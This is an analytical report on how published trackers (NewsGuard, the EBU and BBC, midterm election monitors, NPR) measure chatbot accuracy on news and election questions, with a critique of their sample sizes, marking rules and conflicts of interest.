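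A financial or political interest is a reason to check a tracker's choice of questions and its marking more closely, but not to dismiss it. Nearly every organization that runs a tracker has some interest in the result. AI companies are no more neutral, and Metaxa and Engler expect them to share data reluctantly because researchers may use it to criticize them.

The choice of questions matters most if a tracker is meant to describe ordinary use. Jonathan Nagler of New York University analyzed real chatbot queries, as Bode and Groome (2026) describe in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. Political questions made up 5% to 18% of the queries in his datasets, and people asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for. A set of test questions full of conspiracy theories can reveal a serious weakness, but its failure rate does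 not show how often ordinary users get a wrong answer.

Continuity is the quality that published trackers most often lack. Most tests, including the Canadian news audit, cover a few days or weeks. Exceptions include AI Watchman, which has sent models the same articles for months, and the election panel that Cen and colleagues ran for 16 weeks.

### NewsGuard's false-claim monitor

NewsGuard has tested chatbots on false news claims since July 2024, monthly at first and quarterly since 2026. Each round uses 10 false claims spreading at the time. As in its test of the Pravda network, NewsGuard puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request for propaganda. With 10 or 11 chatbots, this produces 300 or 330 answers. NewsGuard classifies each answer as a debunk, a repetition of the false claim or a non-response.

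In its anniversary report, NewsGuard (2025) compared August 2025 with August 2024 and said the rate of false answers had almost doubled. The table adds other rounds whose results are public. The June figures come from Talbot and Olson's report on that month, the July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and the last row from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

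| Round | False answers | Non-responses | Debunks | False answers plus non-responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| January 2026 | Over 28% | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |

NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May 2026, but its public announcement gives no percentage. Readers have to fill in a form to get the full report.

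Between August 2024 and August 2025, false answers rose from 18% to 35% of prompts, while false answers and non-responses together fell from 49% to 35%. The chatbots declined almost a third of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025, so users became more likely to get a correct debunk but also more likely to get a falsehood. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the false share rose less, from 26% (18/69) to 35%.

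Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how much more harm a false answer does than no answer. If a false answer is *w* times as harmful, the total harm per 100 prompts was:

August 2024: 18w + 31

August 2025: 35w

The two are equal when *w* is 31/17, or about 1.8. So the chatbots had become worse if we count a false answer as at least twice as bad as a refusal, but had improved if we count them as equally bad.

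A plain refusal is a good response to a request for an article that spreads a hoax, but NewsGuard's combined measure apparently counts it as a failure. Some of the refusals that disappeared after 2024 may therefore have been worth keeping. Separate figures for the three kinds of prompt would show whether they were, but the announcements combine them.

The comparison also relies on a single month from each year. The rate of false answers rose by 17 points in the year to August 2025, but 15 points of that rise came between July and August 2025. The list of chatbots fell from 11 to ten in that month, but this explains very little of the jump, because even if the missing chatbot had made no false statements in July, the other ten would have averaged only 22%. NewsGuard suggested that July's low figure might reflect a month with fewer fast-moving stories. By the same reasoning, August's high figure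 might reflect a month with more of them, and the change from the previous year might also reflect a difference in the news.

A rough calculation shows how much the result can change just because the ten claims are new. Suppose the false-answer rates for individual claims have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, because some claims fool many chatbots and others fool few. The average over ten claims then has a standard error of 25/√10, or about 8 points, and the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 11. Two rounds could therefore differ by 20 points even if the chatbots had not changed. The real spread may be smaller, but outsiders can't calculate it unless NewsGuard publishes the results for each claim.

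The rise in false answers may still be real, but its size is much less certain than the drop in non-responses. Non-responses disappeared too steadily, and the change was too large, to blame on the choice of claims. The drop also fits the companies' updates, which let their chatbots answer more prompts and search the web, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

### Thirty answers for each chatbot

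NewsGuard kept its scores anonymous for the first year. It named the chatbots in its anniversary report, saying its data on individual companies had become robust enough to do so. Axios reported false-answer rates of 57% for Inflection's chatbot and 47% for Perplexity. Claude and Gemini had the lowest rates. Claude's had not changed in a year, and Gemini's had risen from 7% to 17%.

These percentages all match a whole number of answers out of 30, so each probably comes from a single round, not a year of data. Gemini's rise would then be from two false answers to five. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about four times in ten.

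If a chatbot gives 12 false answers out of 30, its false-answer rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 58%. That interval assumes the 30 answers are independent, but they come from only ten claims, each tested with three prompts. A chatbot that has found a convincing hoax page may repeat the hoax for all three. If the intraclass correlation is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, so the 30 answers carry about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 19–65%.

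Rankings within one round are somewhat safer than comparisons over time, because all the chatbots face the same claims. The gap between Inflection's 57% and Gemini's 17% is hard to explain by chance, but two chatbots at 37% and 43% would be only two answers apart. Combining 12 monthly rounds would have given 360 answers about 120 claims for each chatbot, a much better basis for naming companies.

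### NewsGuard's critics and its products

In one of several published replies to critics, NewsGuard defended its anonymous scores by arguing that, with social media, blaming one company at a time had distracted attention from industry-wide faults. It later named the chatbots, saying the stakes had become too high to stay silent. Both arguments are about how to influence companies, but anonymous averages also have a practical defect for readers, who can't check whether a change came from one chatbot or all of them.

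The paper is right that leading and hostile prompts are realistic, but nobody has shown that a third of real users ask for propaganda. Its result measures how the chatbots handle a deliberately difficult mix of prompts.

NewsGuard offers researchers recent false claims and prompts on request. This is better than complete secrecy and keeps the test out of training data, but it does not let readers check a published percentage, which was one of the objections Alyukov and colleagues raised.

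NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It says it licenses its data to technology companies, and it promotes the data as a way to fine-tune models and add safeguards. The test claims come from the same catalogue, so an AI company that bought it would have something close to the answer key. NewsGuard has launched a competing chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which answers only from sources NewsGuard has approved. It plans to share revenue with publishers and to ask the most frequent users to subscribe.

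To support its case, NewsGuard says on the product's page that, after more than a year of monthly reviews, 11 leading models had spread false claims "on average 35% of the time". In the anniversary report, the same figure is for ten chatbots in August 2025 alone, and it is the highest in the table above, but a reader of the product's page could take it for an average over the year. When the 35% appears without a month, it is worth checking against the dated series. NewsGuard's checks of individual claims are usually detailed, and this problem does not cast doubt on them.

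### When journalists do the marking

The BBC and the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, tested assistants on ordinary questions about the news. The BBC published a first study in February 2025. For the second study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of 30 questions in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audiences, and most broadcasters translated them into their own language.

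Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, added editorial comment, and context. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. The EBU found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81%.

| Fault rated significant | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
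| Context | 14% |
| Any fault | 45% |

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. If Google had fixed only Gemini's links, the overall rate could have fallen by several points without any change in the factual accuracy of the answers.

The study is especially useful for identifying which news questions assistants answer badly. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Changing a tracker's mix of developing stories and settled facts could therefore make its reported rate of issues rise or fall, even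 if the assistants stayed the same.

Trained journalists can notice faults that a judge model or a short answer key would miss. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini used a satirical radio segment as a factual source and added words to a quotation from it. An accuracy score alone would not have captured all of this. But judging context and editorial tone is subjective, so a strict newsroom may find more faults than a lenient one. This weakens comparisons between countries unless the same people also mark a shared set of answers.

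The broadcasters also had a stake in the results. They were judging how assistants handled their own journalism, and they used the findings to ask for stricter oversight, clearer credit and more control over their content. They began the questions with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible". That is a sensible way to test whether an assistant misrepresents a broadcaster, but few people phrase questions that way, and the instruction may have produced more sourcing faults than an ordinary question would.

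The EBU warns against comparing the 45% directly with the BBC's earlier study, which covered only one publisher. A closer comparison is between the BBC's own results in the two rounds, where the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. This is evidence of improvement, but the international team had revised the method and questions for the second round, which also used free versions of the products, unlike the first. If the BBC's second result is based on the 30 shared questions and four assistants, it comes from about 120 answers and has a margin of error of roughly nine points.

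Refusals fell in this study as well, from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the international one. The BBC recorded better answers over much the same period in which NewsGuard recorded more false ones. These results are compatible because assistants had rarely refused ordinary questions, so better search could improve the average answer. They had often refused questions about false claims, and answering those questions instead made them more likely to repeat a hoax.

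### Tracking the 2026 midterms

Several trackers covered the American midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a group that describes its work as research and development for democracy, ran the largest of those described here. It commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to question seven AI products about 63 close House, Senate and governor's races. The questions copied popular Google autocomplete suggestions word for word, which is a good way to avoid questions that only a researcher would ask.

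An October account by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, covers 151,872 answers, but its error rates depend partly on an October sample whose size it does not give. In that sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, or 10.9% when misleading claims also counted.

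On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. But Claude had been among the best in NewsGuard's August 2025 test. A newer version may have behaved differently, but the two tests also require different skills, since an assistant that is good at challenging a hoax can still give last year's registration deadline.

How Claude was accessed might explain some of its errors. The October announcement does not specify which model versions answered, or whether they used the app or the API. If Claude answered without searching the web, outdated deadlines would be expected, and a voter using the app with search might have received better answers. The group planned to publish its full methodology with the final report.

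The monitor has a political interest. It included questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates in ten important races, but its announcement mentions no matching set about Republicans. Tim Chambers, the head of Dewey Digital, expected the results to help people prepare "AI strategies". This interest is less likely to affect the voting questions, because election officials publish the right answers. The findings on attacks should not be used to judge whether assistants treat the two parties equally.

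In Spanish, 32% of attempts at voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. Spanish speakers are probably at a real disadvantage, but these figures combine providers' decisions not to answer with technical failures, which a provider would need to fix in different ways.

### Fake polls in 869 answers

The same monitor provides the best example of what daily collection can reveal. On 20 October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. Several major polling averages had included its numbers. In *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, Innovating for the Public Good (2026) searched the stored answers for the firm's name and found 869 that quoted one of its polls. These answers covered 15 races and appeared on 83 of the 85 days of collection.

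Nobody had designed a question about Wedgewood, but the search was possible because the monitor had kept the full text of the answers. A record of citations would not have been enough, since the assistants never cited Wedgewood's own website. They took the figures from sites that compile polls, most often 270toWin, which 481 of the answers cited.

Copilot produced 298 of these answers, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147 and Gemini only 13. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none of those the group reviewed questioned the pollster. Marking the earlier answers as ordinary errors would be unfair, because professional aggregators had accepted the same data. Under a dated answer key, they would count as consistent with the evidence at the time but false given later evidence.

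The published count stops on the day of the admission, so it shows how far the false numbers had spread but not how long the assistants kept repeating them afterwards. Answers from the following two weeks would show that for each product.

### Three smaller election tests

States United asked ChatGPT and Google AI about voting in two rounds. In September and October 2025, it found verifiable errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's. In January and February 2026, it found none from either product. The drop may not reflect improvement alone, because the first round covered six states and 497 answers, while the second covered three states and 402 answers.

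Google's zero is also weaker evidence of improvement than ChatGPT's, because Google switched to lists of links during the second round, and a list with no explanatory text contains hardly anything that a marker could call wrong. ChatGPT continued to write full answers.

The accuracy standard was also narrow, since an answer that correctly named only three of nine candidates counted as having no factual error. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all answers. The accuracy and omission results are both useful, as long as nobody reports accuracy without the omissions.

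ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, wrote 15 ordinary prompts and five hostile ones for each of ten states for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). It used them in English and Spanish with six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. That makes 400 prompts per model and 2,400 in total, so each model can have answered each prompt only once.

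The sample is large enough to compare the models' overall results, but too small to support claims about one state. Each model has 20 answers per state in each language, so if two are wrong, the error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3–30%. The hostile prompts also need separate results, because an increase in their share would lower the average score even if the models had not changed.

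Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. So more than half of the election answers failed without containing a factual error. Readers need the rules for scoring bias and source selection to judge whether those failures were serious.

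Researchers at MIT were more cautious about their own project. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they thought it was too early to draw definite conclusions about bias or accuracy across chatbots, because they were still developing statistical methods for the data. A team whose tracker collects thousands of answers quickly can easily publish a total before working out how uncertain it is.

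### Chatbots against search engines

Most trackers report how often assistants fail but not how people would have fared without them. The July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison by putting the same 30 questions to four search engines and the six chatbots. The questions included a neutral and a leading one about each of the 15 foreign falsehoods. The test left out the propaganda requests that NewsGuard uses in its own monitor.

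NPR marked each chatbot answer on three criteria: whether it opened with a correct answer or challenged the false premise, whether it analysed the claim accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three was a debunk, one that met none was a complete failure, and anything else was "muddled". The chatbots' success rate of about three-quarters counts only debunks.

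NPR used a narrower definition of failure to compare chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the claim at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the claim uncritically. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%) and search engines in 18 of 120 searches (15%).

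A search engine passed if its results included one relevant link that gave background without repeating the falsehood, even if a user had to scroll past several bad links to reach it. A chatbot had to challenge the claim in its own text. The chatbots did better even though these rules, if anything, favoured the search engines.

The result is still less certain than 300 observations suggest, because they all concern the same 15 claims. The search engines also included Yandex, which is Russian. Leaving it out would reverse the result only if it accounted for more than 12 of the search engines' 18 failures. With exactly 12, the other three engines would have six failures in 90 searches, the same 6.7% rate as the chatbots.

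The AI summaries above the search results failed most often overall, but their performance varied widely by search engine. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims, while Google's AI Overviews debunked most of them. An average for "AI search" can hide a difference this large. The summaries were also not all tested on the same questions, because Google displayed one for all but three of the 30 queries and Bing for fewer than half.

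Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers marked as failures still offered useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Google's first point is fair if someone uses the results to estimate how often its users see propaganda, but it doesn't affect the comparison between chatbots and search engines, because both received the same questions.

The second point depends on where the useful context appears. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, but it came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. The researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but do little good after a long repetition of the falsehood. Reporting muddled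 answers separately, as NPR's marking allows, is fairer than counting them as either successes or complete failures.

The companies also changed their products in response. Google said it had already updated some of the answers, and the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft stopped producing an AI summary. If NPR repeated the same questions, Bing might appear to have improved even if its summaries were just as bad on similar claims. A tracker that shares failures with a provider should move those questions out of its main series and test new ones of the same type.

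### From 90% right to 90% failing

The first row on voting below comes from an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, which Bode and Groome summarize. Answers about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote were mostly 92–95% accurate. Some models declined to answer, and accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

| Source and date of test | Questions | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
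|---|---|---|---|
| Bode and Groome, on the Princeton audit, 2026 | Voting rules and eligibility | An inaccurate answer | About 5–8% |
| States United, January–February 2026 | Voting and candidates | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October 2026 | How to vote | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Foreign propaganda claims | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
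| NewsGuard, January 2026 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| EBU, May–June 2025 | Audience questions about the news | A significant fault of any kind | 45% |
| Bloomberg Law, on Forum AI, published May 2026 | Elections | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The marking rules alone can account for much of this range. In the same set of answers, the broadcasters' journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20%, a significant fault of any kind in 45%, and some fault, significant or not, in 81%. Forum AI's election result can likewise be 36% or 90%, depending on the marking rule.

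A test that requires an answer to pass several checks will produce a high failure rate even if no single check is especially harsh. Suppose 36% of answers fail on accuracy, 60% fail on bias and 60% fail on sources, all independently. The share that fails at least one check is:

1 − (0.64 × 0.40 × 0.40) = 0.90

The 60% figures are only an illustration, and in practice the faults probably overlap. But a fourth check would raise the combined failure rate further, so that rate means little without the rate for each check.

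Counting only factual errors narrows the range from 0–90% to roughly 0–36%. The remaining variation reflects the questions and products as much as the marking. Election officials publish a registration deadline in one place, while a question about a campaign dispute may require several sources and current reports. False claims are also harder to reject before anyone has fact-checked them. In research by Wack and colleagues that Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had.

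Question format matters too. Four of the six chatbots in Stanford HAI's February 2026 test scored above 90% on same-day news, but the test used multiple-choice questions about true reports, with five options each. Those scores aren't directly comparable with NewsGuard's, which come from open prompts about false reports.
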